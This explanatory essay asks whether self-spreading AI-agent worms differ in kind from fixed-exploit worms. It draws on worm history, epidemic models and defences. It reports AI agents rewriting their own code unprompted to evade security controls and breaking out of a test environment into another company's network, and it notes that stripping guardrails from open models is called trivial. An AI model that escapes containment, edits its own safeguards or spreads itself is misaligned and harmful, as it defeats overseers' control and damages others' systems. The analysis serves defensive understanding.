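# Does an adaptive AI agent differ in kind from a fixed-exploit worm?

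## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person starting each copy. A virus, in the strict sense, attaches itself to another program and runs when that program runs, though many writers use "virus" for both. The Morris worm made the idea famous in November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program intended to measure the size of the early internet and lost control of it within hours. Later worms did more harm. In 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya locked or destroyed data in organisations across the world, including hospitals.

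In June 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a different kind of worm, one that uses an AI model to choose its attacks. On an isolated test network, the worm copied itself onto more than half of the machines. The researchers call it a fundamentally new threat. This claim matters because the history of worms is some of the best evidence of what such a program would do outside the laboratory, unless they are right, in which case it is a poor guide.

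### What a worm has to do

Guan and colleagues divide a worm's work into three tasks. To spread, a program has to do all three: find a machine it can reach (discovery), get into it (exploitation), and start a copy of itself there (replication). The copy then repeats the process.

Imagine a dental surgery with a server that holds the appointment book, a computer at the reception desk and a printer, all on the same network. Patients book through a web page on the server, and a mistake in the page lets text typed into the name box reach the server as a command if it has the right form. This mistake is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is an error in software or its setup that lets an outsider do something they should not be able to do. The text that uses the mistake to gain access is an exploit. A patch is the change to the booking software that removes the mistake.

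While the company that makes the booking software doesn't know about the mistake, the flaw is a zero-day, and the surgery has no patch to install. Once the company publishes the details and a patch, the flaw is a known one. Attackers can then read about it too, and any surgery that has put off the update remains vulnerable.

An attacker can sometimes get in without any flaw in the software. The printer may still have its factory password, a set-up mistake that somebody at the surgery has to correct because no update will. Or the attacker may use stolen credentials, such as the receptionist's user name and password, which the server accepts as it was designed to.

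A worm built around the booking flaw would look for servers with that booking page, send prepared text to each one, and install itself wherever the text worked. If a surgery had installed the patch, the worm would have nothing else to try. A worm's repertoire is the full set of ways it can break into a system. Some worms carry several exploits, but a worm is still a fixed-exploit worm if its author wrote the repertoire in advance and the repertoire does not grow as the worm spreads.

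An AI agent is a system in which an AI model picks an action, carries it out through software tools, reads the result and picks the next action. An adaptive agent here means one that works out how to attack each target at run time and revises its approach after failure. At the surgery, it might fail to get in through the booking page, then try the printer and find a password that opens the server.

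To do this, the model needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a working routine. The harness in the Toronto experiment split each attack into stages, kept a record of what had failed, and made the agent abandon approaches that were not working. The model was open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters (the numbers set by training) and run it on their own hardware. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 467*, reduces the method to an open-weight model and a well-designed harness.

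Open weights matter because they remove an off switch. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had broken out of a test environment and into the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents' parameters never left OpenAI's own machines, so someone could have shut them down as a last resort. A worm that runs a downloaded model on the computers it has broken into can't be stopped this way. Experts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) expected open models to be capable of a similar break-in within months, and one called stripping the safety guardrails from an open model "trivial".

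### The argument from the worm record

Some people take comfort from the history of worms. Set out in steps, their argument runs as follows.

1. Self-spreading software has escaped its makers' control many times.
2. The damage was limited each time.
3. Defenders learned from these outbreaks and made later ones harder to cause.
4. A self-spreading AI agent would resemble earlier worms in whatever it was that kept the damage limited.
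5. So the early failures of self-spreading AI would do limited damage too, and defenders would learn from them.

This is a reconstruction. Two essays come close to it, and each supplies a different part.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry supplies the second and fourth steps. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he asks what would happen if AI systems went "feral", reproducing without human supervision, and takes computer viruses as the closest analogue. A new virus gives its maker a temporary advantage, but defenders update their protection long before every computer is infected. This contest has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. Boudry expects feral AI to be very hard to stamp out completely, and thinks self-replicating agents should probably be banned outright, but he is optimistic about how much harm they would do.

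*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) addresses the third step, learning. It describes the Morris worm as a lesson that came with little harm, a domestic accident whose motives people could work out afterwards. Within weeks, the worm led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), at Carnegie Mellon University. The essay argues that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in could serve the same purpose. The foundation is less optimistic about deliberate attacks, because malicious actors will not explain their methods afterwards. The institutions that grew out of the Morris worm also took until about 2005 to build, and the foundation does not think defenders will have that much time again.

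The third premise holds up fairly well. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) found that individual hackers regularly launched large worms between 1998 and 2005, and that better security has since made this much harder. The second premise is shakier, because some of the limits on the damage had little to do with defence. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch, and the makers of NotPetya designed it to limit damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of the two could plausibly have done damage on the order of $100 billion, at least ten times what either did. The Morris worm was also caught quickly partly because its author made a mistake, which defenders cannot count on the next attacker to do. Kelty writes in *The Morris Worm* that it made far more copies of itself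 than Morris had estimated and overloaded machines, so people noticed it at once.

*You can't just unplug superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same history to support the opposite conclusion. It lists the Morris worm, WannaCry and several others as proof that code is very hard to get rid of once it has spread. This doesn't contradict Boudry's point that the damage was limited, because a worm can survive for years on neglected machines and do little further harm there.

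Other critics object to relying on experience at all. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that when some experts consider the collapse of society possible, nobody should wait for a disaster to learn from. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting flaws in host machines. The first point is about stakes. It would apply equally if an AI agent resembled WannaCry in every respect that mattered, so it doesn't settle whether one does.

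### The objection from adaptation

The objection from adaptation targets the fourth step, which introduces the resemblance. Guan and colleagues argue that every earlier worm shipped with attacks its designer had chosen, so patching a finite set of flaws was enough to interrupt its spread. An agent that composes its attacks as it goes has no such finite set, they argue, so patching the flaw it used yesterday closes one path and leaves the others open.

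Two outside experts described the difference more briefly to the press. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, an AI security nonprofit, said in Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026) that AI gives the worm a "brain" that looks for any bug, while earlier worms looked for particular ones. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who did not take part in the experiment, told Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*, that older worms could only follow their designer's instructions, while this one can learn.

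This objection is stronger than simply saying that AI is different, because it identifies the mechanism that limited past damage and gives a reason to expect that mechanism to fail. It is also easy to overstate. The claim that patching one flaw will not stop the agent is almost true by definition. The claim that patching in general will not stop it is much stronger, and the claim that no earlier defence against worms will stop it is stronger still. Suppose the dental surgery installs the booking patch, changes the printer's password and blocks the printer from connecting to the server. These existing defences close all three of those routes to the agent.

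Guan and colleagues seem to accept as much in their recommendations for defence, which include network isolation, "zero trust" (each machine must prove its identity, even to its neighbours) and using their own agent to find and patch flaws before an attacker finds them. Defenders knew the first two long before 2026. It is a little odd to recommend them against a threat that they call "qualitatively new", which suggests that the phrase needs a definition.

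One workable test is whether the remedies that ended past worm outbreaks can also end an outbreak of an adaptive agent. The agent differs in kind from a fixed-exploit worm if they cannot, and in degree if they still work but must be faster, broader or more expensive.

The answer depends on how finely one describes a remedy. The remedies to compare are practices, such as removing flaws, cutting machines off from one another and blocking the traffic worms use to spread. If the remedy for WannaCry were instead "install that particular patch", almost any new attack would count as different in kind, even another fixed-exploit worm with a different exploit, and that can't be what anyone means by the phrase.

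A difference of degree can still be large. Halstead and Righetti studied the danger of AI helping a person write a powerful exploit that then goes into a worm, which could itself be of the old kind. In 2025 they asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and forecasters to suppose that such help was widely available. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled. All the existing remedies might apply to such a worm and still come too late for many people.

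### Three abilities under one word

The word "adaptive" covers three abilities that an agent could have separately: changing tactics, finding new flaws, and rewriting its own code. Each creates a different problem for defenders.

Changing tactics is the most modest of the three. The agent at the surgery gives up on the booking page and tries the printer. It may know only textbook tricks, but it gets more attempts at each machine and can use a password found on one machine to get into another. Much of what Lie calls learning is this kind of change. The harness's record of findings grew, and the copies partly shared it, but the Toronto team did not retrain the model or tell the worm to improve it. A patch still stops such an agent from using the flaw it fixes, but an owner who has fixed the flaw in the news can no longer assume the machine is safe.

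Finding new flaws can mean at least three things. The agent might discover a zero-day in the booking software, which would expose every surgery that runs it and leave their owners with no patch to install. It might read about a flaw published last week and build an exploit from the description, in which case a patch exists and the defender has to install it on each machine before the agent gets there. Or it might notice that this surgery never changed its printer's password, which no catalogue would list but which is easy to fix. The Toronto worm did the second and third of these. It read public advisories to find and use flaws too recent to be in its model's training data. Only a zero-day makes patching impossible, and even then the surgery can disconnect the server.

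Malware that rewrites its own code is older than AI. Boudry mentions viruses that mutate their code to stay ahead of antivirus software. This disguise defeats scanners that look for a familiar pattern, but it doesn't give a worm access to new machines. If a booking page has been patched, a disguised worm still can't get in through it. The Toronto agents sometimes changed their own code, without being told to, to get around security controls on the machine where they were running. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to restrain an agent with software that the agent can edit.

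A worm would be more worrying if each copy tried to improve on its parent. *Adaptive agentic worms are here*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the harness in the Toronto experiment was supposed to stay the same from one generation to the next. If copies varied, and the better ones spread further, the whole population could become more capable without any agent planning it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare the effect of clean-up to antibiotic resistance, in a passage that Boudry quotes and accepts, because removing most copies but not all of them would favour the ones that can evade it. This would be adaptation in a much stronger sense than trying the printer after the booking page. In every paper on evolving harnesses that the LessWrong post's author had seen, a separate program outside the agents ran the process.

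## Why do worm outbreaks end, and what would keep one going?

Whether the old remedies would work on an adaptive agent depends on what ended past worm outbreaks. In the first hours, factors other than patching stopped the spread, and several of them were not defences. Patching, the usual explanation, mattered mostly before an outbreak began and in the weeks after it peaked.

### How a worm grows

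In July 2001, a worm called Code Red attacked web servers that ran Microsoft software. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described its growth with one equation:

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, *t* is time in hours, and da/dt is the rate at which that share grows. *K* is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and breaks into per hour at the start, when hardly any others are infected. The factor (1 − a) slows growth as the worm spreads. Code Red tried addresses at random, so once half the vulnerable machines were infected, half of its hits landed on machines that already had a copy and did not spread the worm further.

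The number of infected machines follows an S-shaped curve, which epidemiologists also use for infections in a population that mixes at random. The number grows exponentially at first, then levels off as the worm runs out of new machines to infect.

Staniford and colleagues tested the equation against the hourly rate of probes reaching one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service. Because the worm picked addresses at random, this rate should rise and fall with the number of infected machines worldwide. A value of K = 1.8 per hour fitted the data for 19 July reasonably well. With that value, infections double about every 23 minutes at first, and the worm spreads from 1% to 99% of vulnerable machines in about five hours.

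This equation can't explain why outbreaks end, because Staniford and colleagues treated the number of vulnerable machines as fixed, ignored patching, and assumed that infected machines stay infected. Those are fair approximations for a single day, but over a longer period they imply that the worm reaches every vulnerable machine and stays there permanently.

### What ended four outbreaks

The table compares Code Red with three later worms. The Code Red figures come from *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown), the Slammer figures from *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), and the Witty figures from *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004). All three teams watched blocks of mostly unused internet addresses, where nearly all traffic comes from scans or attacks. The sources for WannaCry are the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) and *WannaCry*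 (2017) by Kryptos Logic, the security firm that ran the kill switch.

| Worm and start of outbreak | Patch available beforehand | Machines infected | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red (second version), 19 July 2001 | 23 days | More than 359,000 | Under 14 hours |
| Slammer, 25 January 2003 | Up to about six months | At least 75,000 | Over 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes |
| Witty, 19 March 2004 | 1 day | At most 12,000 | Peak after 45 minutes |
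| WannaCry, 12 May 2017 | 59 days | More than 200,000 | Within a day |

A patch existed before each of these outbreaks, but patching during the outbreaks did little to stop them. None of these accounts gives a percentage for each cause of decline, but the order of importance is fairly clear.

Slammer and Witty ran out of machines they could infect. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. After about three minutes, the worm's copies were sending so many probes that they saturated the networks, which slowed its growth. Many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour. Moore and colleagues found that this relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every machine it could.

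Witty also saturated its targets before anyone could react, but then it declined unusually fast. Half of the infected machines had stopped scanning after 12 hours, and only about 1,000 were still scanning after two and a half days (Fisher, 2004, *Fast-Moving Worm Crashes Computers*). Filtering and clean-up helped, but Shannon and Moore think the main cause was that the worm kept overwriting random parts of each machine's hard disk until the machine crashed. An author who wanted a worm to last would leave out the code that does this.

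Code Red and WannaCry stopped because of their own code. Code Red contained a timer that made its copies stop spreading and switch to another task at midnight UTC on 19 July. A few machines had dropped out earlier because somebody patched, rebooted or filtered them, but Moore and colleagues saw most infected machines stop spreading the worm in the hour before midnight. By then, the worm had already found most of the servers it was going to find.

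WannaCry's kill switch was a web address that each copy tried to contact when it started. If it got an answer, the copy shut down. Nobody had registered the address until a researcher at Kryptos Logic did so on the evening of 12 May, the day the outbreak began. The firm estimates that the worm had disrupted a few hundred thousand systems by then, and that over the next two weeks it broke into another 2 to 3 million, where the switch kept the ransomware from running. The second figure is much less certain because it rests on contacts from about 727,000 internet addresses and on assumptions about how many machines shared each one, and the firm has a stake in the result.

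Code Red's return is the clearest evidence that patching weakens a worm. Some infected machines had wrong clocks, which kept the worm alive until its timer allowed it to spread again on 1 August. The code was the same, but K had fallen to about 0.7 per hour. A worm that tries random addresses finds targets more slowly when fewer machines are vulnerable, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in the 11 days between outbreaks.

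Moore and colleagues checked more directly by testing ten thousand of the originally infected machines each day. Only about a third had the patch when the worm came back, and the share rose to 64% afterwards. This survey is probably the better guide to patching, because some of the missing machines may have been switched off or behind a firewall by then. The second wave was smaller, with about 275,000 infected machines on its first day.

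Patching probably did more good before the outbreaks began, by protecting machines that the worms could otherwise have infected. Nobody counted those machines, so the size of the effect is unknown. Kryptos Logic thought WannaCry would have done far more damage if it had appeared before the patch of 14 March 2017. In England's National Health Service, every infected organisation was running Windows machines that were unpatched or too old for regular support. The National Audit Office adds that properly managed firewalls would have protected these organisations whether or not they had patched.

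The patch came too late to help Witty's victims much. They had all installed security software, but the worm attacked that software, and they had one day to update it. Shannon and Moore concluded that the patch model "has failed spectacularly".

Code Red's timer, Witty's destructive payload and WannaCry's kill switch were all limits that the worms' authors built in, on purpose or by mistake. They are not evidence that defenders can contain the next worm, whether it uses a fixed exploit or an adaptive AI agent, and this weakens the argument from the worm record in one respect.

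### What patching leaves behind

A worm can keep spreading for years after a patch is released, because the patch protects only the machines whose owners install it.

Code Red came back every month for as long as Staniford and colleagues followed it, and grew stronger each time for reasons they could not explain. WannaCry also persisted after its kill switch was activated. In March 2018, Kryptos Logic (2018) recorded about 100 million attempts to contact the switch, from 2.7 million internet addresses. The number of machines was probably lower, because many internet providers change a computer's address from time to time. Moore and colleagues had the same problem with Code Red in August 2001, when they saw two million addresses over a fortnight but never more than 143,000 active in any ten minutes.

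The switch also worked only for copies that could reach it. After new outbreaks at Boeing and at state agencies in Connecticut, Kryptos Logic warned that a failed internet connection could be enough to set off another. By then people had also altered the worm. Sophos' *The WannaCry hangover* counted more than 4.3 million blocked attempts to spread in August 2019, nearly all by modified versions. The versions Sophos analysed could bypass the kill switch, but almost all had lost the ability to encrypt files, so they did little harm to the machines they infected. They could still infect only machines without the 2017 patch.

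WannaCry is not unusual. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected with the Conficker worm six years after the flaw it exploited was patched.

Mozi, a more recent case, spreads by itself among routers, video recorders and similar devices, and links them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. It was still active in 2025, although many people thought it had ended in late 2023, when somebody (it is unclear who) sent out an update that removed the infection. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, compared with earlier estimates of 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022. Mozi was still using the same old flaws, apparently with nobody maintaining it.

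A worm with a fixed set of exploits can survive like this indefinitely on neglected machines. Some machines never get the patch, perhaps because the manufacturer no longer updates them, and restarting them may remove the worm but not the flaw. New vulnerable machines also appear, for instance when somebody connects an old device or reinstalls old software. The worm cannot get back into patched machines, but an adaptive agent might.

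### A model with a way back

A slightly larger model makes the difference precise. It puts every machine into one of three groups. *S* is the share of machines that are vulnerable, *I* is the share that are infected, and *R* is the share that are protected, so the three add up to 1. Four rates, all per day, move machines between the groups:

- The spread rate, β, is the number of machines that one infected machine would break into per day if all the others were vulnerable. It plays the part of K in the earlier equation.
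- The clean-up rate, γ, is the share of infected machines that people clean and protect.
- The patching rate, μ, is the share of vulnerable machines that people protect before the worm arrives.
- The re-exposure rate, ω, is the share of protected machines that become open to attack again because there is a new way in.

The equations keep account of the traffic between the groups:

dS/dt = −βSI − μS + ωR

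dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI + μS − ωR

In the dental surgery example, the server moves from S to R when the owner installs the booking patch. If somebody then publishes a flaw in the server's operating system, an agent that can use this flaw has a new way in, so for that agent the server is back in S until the owner installs the next patch. The server stays in R for a worm that carries only the booking exploit.

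Whether an outbreak can last depends on what happens when the worm is rare. With almost no infected machines about, S and R settle where the flows between them balance, at μS = ωR. Since S and R then add up to 1, the vulnerable share is

S = ω/(ω + μ)

The number of infected machines grows if each one infects others faster than people clean it up, which means βS has to be greater than γ. Putting in the value for S gives the condition for persistence:

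(β/γ) · ω/(ω + μ) > 1

The first factor, β/γ, is the number of machines that one infected machine would break into before somebody cleaned it, if every other machine were vulnerable. The second is the share of machines that are vulnerable once patching and re-exposure balance. If the product is above 1, each infected machine infects more than one other on average, and patching can't eliminate the worm at the current rates.

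For a fixed-exploit worm in this model, ω is zero, so machines that leave S never return. Eventually too few remain in S for the worm to replace the copies it loses, and it dies out. This can take a while, and the first wave can be very large because nearly every machine may be vulnerable at the start. Slammer, for example, caused almost all of its infections in the first wave.

Infectious diseases show the same contrast. People who have had measles are normally immune for life, as are most people who have had the full vaccine. An outbreak ends when too few people can still catch the disease, but the disease persists because children are born without immunity. Influenza viruses keep changing, so protection against last year's strains may work poorly against this year's, and the vaccine needs regular updates. A fixed-exploit worm resembles measles, with newly connected, unpatched devices taking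 the place of newborn children. An agent that kept finding new ways in would be closer to influenza. The comparison covers only the loss of protection, because influenza viruses change by mutation and selection, whereas an agent could search for a weakness deliberately.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. They are round figures and do not come from measurements of any AI agent.

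Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.2 and μ = 0.05 per day. Then an infected machine at first breaks into one other machine a day, and people take an average of five days to clean an infected machine and 20 days to patch a vulnerable one. This worm is slow compared with Code Red, whose rate of 1.8 an hour comes to about 43 a day.

With these numbers, β/γ is 5, and the worm persists if 5ω/(ω + 0.05) is greater than 1. This works out as ω above 0.0125, which means that the average protected machine becomes open to attack again about every 80 days. The cases on either side of this line look quite different in the end:

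| Re-exposure rate (ω) | Average time until a protected machine is open again | What happens after the first wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | The worm dies out, eventually halving every 3 to 4 days |
| 0.01 | 100 days | The worm dies out, eventually halving about every 3 weeks |
| 0.05 | 20 days | The worm settles at 12% of machines |

The 12% comes from setting all three rates of change to zero. The infected share is steady only if βS = γ, so S must be 0.2. Balancing the flows in and out of S then gives I = (0.8ω − 0.01)/(0.2 + ω), which is 0.12 when ω is 0.05. The remaining 68% of machines are protected at any given moment, but which machines these are changes from week to week. Each day the worm takes over another 2.4% of all machines, and people clean up the same number.

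The first wave can be far larger than the long-run level of infection. With no patching or re-exposure, and nearly every machine vulnerable at the start, the infected share would peak at about 48%. Patching at the rate in the example lowers the peak, by an amount that depends on how many machines are patched before the worm takes off. For the risk of a sudden disaster, this peak matters more than whether the worm persists.

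Defenders could still end the outbreak in the last row of the table with familiar remedies. They could patch machines within 5 days on average instead of 20, clean up infected machines within 2 days instead of 5, or divide up their networks so that each infected machine reaches fewer than 0.4 others a day. In general, patching alone is enough if μ is greater than ω(β/γ − 1). Here this means protecting vulnerable machines more than four times as fast as new ways in expose the protected ones. By the test proposed earlier, the adaptive agent differs from a fixed-exploit worm in degree, though the difference could be more than many organisations can manage.

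The model may also explain why real worms with fixed exploits persist. New and reinstalled machines have the same effect as a small ω. With Code Red's spread rate and the same clean-up and patching rates, the worm would persist even if the average protected machine were replaced by a vulnerable one only every 12 years. If this happened about every three years (ω = 0.001), the worm would settle at about 0.4% of machines. Persistence alone therefore does not set an adaptive agent apart, but persistence at a high level among machines whose owners install their patches would be new.

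### What the model leaves out

Several of the model's simplifications make the worm look more dangerous than it would be. The model lets any machine attack any other, while real networks have firewalls and internal divisions. It treats every infected machine as equally good at spreading the worm, although a copy that has to run an AI model needs suitable hardware. It also holds the defenders' rates constant, but people patched much faster once Code Red had returned, and a worm that held 12% of all machines would surely get their attention.

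Other simplifications make defense look easier than it is. In the model, cleaning a machine always protects it from reinfection, but a machine cleared of Code Red by a restart could be reinfected minutes later. The model also gives every machine the same chance of being patched, so it has no permanently neglected machines where a worm could survive.

Re-exposure is the roughest part of the model. It assumes that machines become vulnerable again at a steady rate, but a new flaw in a popular program exposes every machine that runs it at once. A real outbreak would probably come in waves, each depending on whether the worm spreads faster than machines are patched. The average ω could look safely low even if a single serious flaw caused most of the damage. The model also counts machines rather than harm, so it gives a hospital server the same weight as a printer.

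The model still helps distinguish the different abilities that "adaptive" can refer to. Code that changes its appearance makes infected machines harder to find, which lowers γ. A larger stock of standard attack techniques makes more machines vulnerable at the start and may raise β. It also lets the agent reinfect some patched machines, but only until their owners have blocked every technique it knows. To keep ω above zero indefinitely, the agent needs a continuing supply of new ways in.

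Newly published flaws can provide this supply without zero-days, because they also make protected machines vulnerable again until their owners install the next patch. The Toronto worm could already use some of these flaws.

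## Did earlier worms already adapt?

Code Red and Slammer each used a single exploit, which makes them easy to model but not very representative. Several of the best-known worms had more than one way to break in. Some used stolen passwords, which no patch can invalidate, and some received new attacks from their creators after release. Guan and colleagues argue that patching a finite set of flaws was enough to interrupt every worm before theirs. If that is wrong, earlier worms already had some of the features they present as new.

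### Five harder cases

The table covers five worms released between 1988 and 2025. The third column matters most because any change while a worm was spreading could count as adaptation.

| Worm | What the authors fixed in advance | What varied | Could a patch have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Two software flaws and a routine for guessing passwords | The passwords it guessed at each site | Partly, because weak passwords remained |
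| Nimda, 2001 | Five routes from machine to machine | The email addresses, folders and servers it found | Partly, because some routes needed no flaw |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | The exploits in each version | The version, since the authors released three | Not at first, because several flaws were zero-days |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Exploits for a known flaw and a routine for stealing credentials | The credentials it stole | No, it also reached patched machines |
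| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | One method, publishing itself with stolen credentials | The credentials, and so the software it could infect | No, it needed no software flaw |

The Morris worm could break into machines in several ways from the start. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, found that it exploited flaws in two common Unix programs, one that delivered mail and one that gave outsiders information about a machine's users. It also guessed passwords. Each machine kept its users' passwords in scrambled form in a file that anyone could read, so the worm could scramble likely words, look for matches, and use the matching passwords to try to log in to other machines. Morris had written the guessing routine in advance, but the passwords it found differed from site to site.

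Programmers at Berkeley circulated a first patch for the mail program in less than 12 hours, and by the following evening they had posted patches for all the flaws. The patches did not protect users whose passwords were dictionary words. To protect those users, Spafford recommended hiding the password file and raising an alarm after repeated guesses. Both measures would hinder any worm that guessed passwords.

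Nimda followed two months after Code Red. CERT/CC (2001), the response team founded after the Morris worm, listed five routes of infection in its first advisory on Nimda, issued on 18 September: email, shared folders, infected websites that passed the worm to visitors, a flaw in Microsoft's web server, and back doors (hidden entrances) left by two earlier worms. Microsoft had patches for the server flaw and for the browser flaw that made email attachments run by themselves, but people could still open the attachment by hand. Patching a server also didn't remove an existing back door, so a server that had only been patched after one of the earlier worms infected it was still open to Nimda.

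Nimda's use of several methods to spread was not entirely new in 2001. eWeek's *Latest Worm Nimda Spreads Via Many Paths* contrasted it with Code Red, which used only one, but also quoted Roman Danyliw, a CERT analyst who had seen other worms exploit several weaknesses.

Stuxnet's developers had something rarer, a stock of zero-days. They built the worm to sabotage industrial equipment, probably in Iran. The security firm Symantec reported in a February 2011 dossier that the worm exploited four Windows flaws that had no patch when it was discovered. Two helped it spread, one through USB drives and one through a printing service. The other two gave it more control over machines it had already entered. It also used a two-year-old flaw and spread through shared folders and industrial software.

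Microsoft patched the USB flaw on 2 August 2010, about five months after the first version of Stuxnet to use it. A security magazine had published the details of the printing flaw in April 2009, 17 months before Microsoft patched it, so the boundary between a zero-day and a known flaw is not always sharp.

Stuxnet's repertoire also grew. Symantec identified versions from June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010, and the USB exploit first appeared in the March version. That version accounted for 69% of the roughly 12,000 infections that Symantec could trace. The new exploit may not explain this share, because the April version was almost identical and infected fewer machines. Symantec suggests that the difference may reflect where the attackers released each version, or the small share of samples it had recovered.

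NotPetya is the clearest case of a worm that patching did not stop. It began to spread on 27 June 2017 through updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian finance program. Inside a company's network, it could exploit the Windows flaw that WannaCry had used the month before, or take login credentials from an infected machine's memory and use them to log in to others. Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* (2018) found that it spread more through stolen credentials, probably because so many organisations had hurried to patch after WannaCry. The worm spread throughout the network of one organisation that had patched 97% of its machines.

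Microsoft's accounts disagree about the order in which the worm tried these routes. Microsoft (2017) wrote that it turned to credentials if the exploits did not work. Gofman (2017), a Microsoft researcher who studied its behaviour on networks, found that it tried the exploits if everything else had failed. Either way, the worm's programmers had written a fallback into it. The agent at the dental surgery does something similar when it gives up on the booking page and tries the printer, but nobody had to plan for the printer beforehand.

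Organisations could limit the damage from NotPetya without a patch by keeping powerful accounts off ordinary machines, because the worm could steal credentials only from accounts that were logged in at the time. Microsoft advised concentrating on preventing credential theft, because a worm that already has valid credentials can log in through the same tools that administrators need.

In September 2025, Shai-Hulud spread through npm packages without needing an exploit. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public registries and build into their software, and npm is one of the largest registries, serving the JavaScript language. Whoever maintains a package can publish new versions with a token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for a token, copied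 itself into the 20 most popular packages that the token could change, and published the result (Krebs on Security, 2025). Other programmers started the new copies, but only by installing packages they wanted for some other reason.

CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, counted more than 500 compromised packages. The registry had accepted valid tokens, as designed, so there was no flaw to patch. CISA told organisations to replace all their developers' credentials, require phishing-resistant logins, and stay on package versions from before 16 September. The last step reversed the usual advice to update, because newer versions could be compromised.

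Nicholas Weaver, who co-wrote the 2002 paper on Code Red, told Krebs on Security that registries should require a person to explicitly approve every new release. This remedy does not depend on how the worm works, so it would also stop an AI agent that had stolen a token, unless the agent could obtain that approval too.

The Shai-Hulud worm kept returning. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that one hijacked account published 639 malicious package versions in an hour in May 2026. The registry then began scanning new releases before anyone could install them. In September, after a gap of 111 days, four packages containing exactly the same malicious code passed the scan, although security firms had been publishing descriptions of that code for months.

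This complicates the model in the previous section, which sets the re-exposure rate of a fixed-exploit worm to zero. The code in those four packages had not changed since May, but it could still reinfect cleaned packages, because maintainers keep creating credentials and attackers keep stealing them. A newly stolen token exposes every package it can change, including cleaned ones. Defenders' actions can therefore contribute to re-exposure even if the worm does not adapt.

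Whether Shai-Hulud's repertoire was fixed depends on what counts as a way to break in. If each token counts separately, the repertoire grew with almost every infection, but so did the Morris worm's each time it guessed a password. Counting methods seems more sensible, because authors write methods and defenders can block them. By that measure, all five worms had fixed repertoires at any given moment, and Stuxnet's grew only when its authors released a new version.

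### New attacks from the author

Long before Stuxnet, security researchers expected worms to receive updates. In a 2002 paper that also modelled Code Red, Staniford and colleagues considered how attackers could control and update worms after releasing them. An attacker who could do this would not have to choose every exploit in advance. If defenders patched one flaw, the attacker could send out an exploit for another.

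Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, came close to adapting. It began with an exploit for a Windows flaw, and about a month later its developers released a version that also spread through USB drives and guessed passwords. Every day, each infected machine calculated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for new code, so the developers could deliver an update by registering just one. Defenders calculated the list too and began registering the addresses first. In 2009 the developers responded by expanding the list to 50,000 addresses a day and letting infected machines pass updates to one another. The machines accepted only code with the developers' digital signature, so defenders could not use an address they had registered to send out code that removed the worm.

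Stuxnet had two update channels. Infected machines could fetch new versions from the attackers' server, and machines on the same local network could exchange versions directly. Liam O Murchu of Symantec told Dark Reading (*Stuxnet Updates Through P2P Communications*, 2010) that the attackers had added the second channel in case they lost control of their servers. The second channel also suited their target, since the computers that program industrial equipment often have no internet connection.

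Similarly, the owners of many botnets send instructions or new programs to machines they have already infected, and defenders try to seize the servers or addresses that carry them. ChainDrop, a worm based on Shai-Hulud that appeared in August 2026, took its commands from the Ethereum blockchain, according to the Russian-language report *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026). Thousands of computers keep copies of this public record, so defenders have no single server to seize. The worm also planted itself in the settings of AI coding assistants.

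Yet ChainDrop spread in the old way. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, quotes Katie Paxton-Fear of the security firm Semgrep, who saw little new in a worm that stole credentials and used them to infect more packages. Worm developers have mostly improved the search for credentials. By September 2026, Shai-Hulud looked for them in 469 places, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026). Such a worm still needs help to acquire a new method, although it otherwise needs no help from the attacker once it has its first foothold, as Trent (2026) notes in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*.

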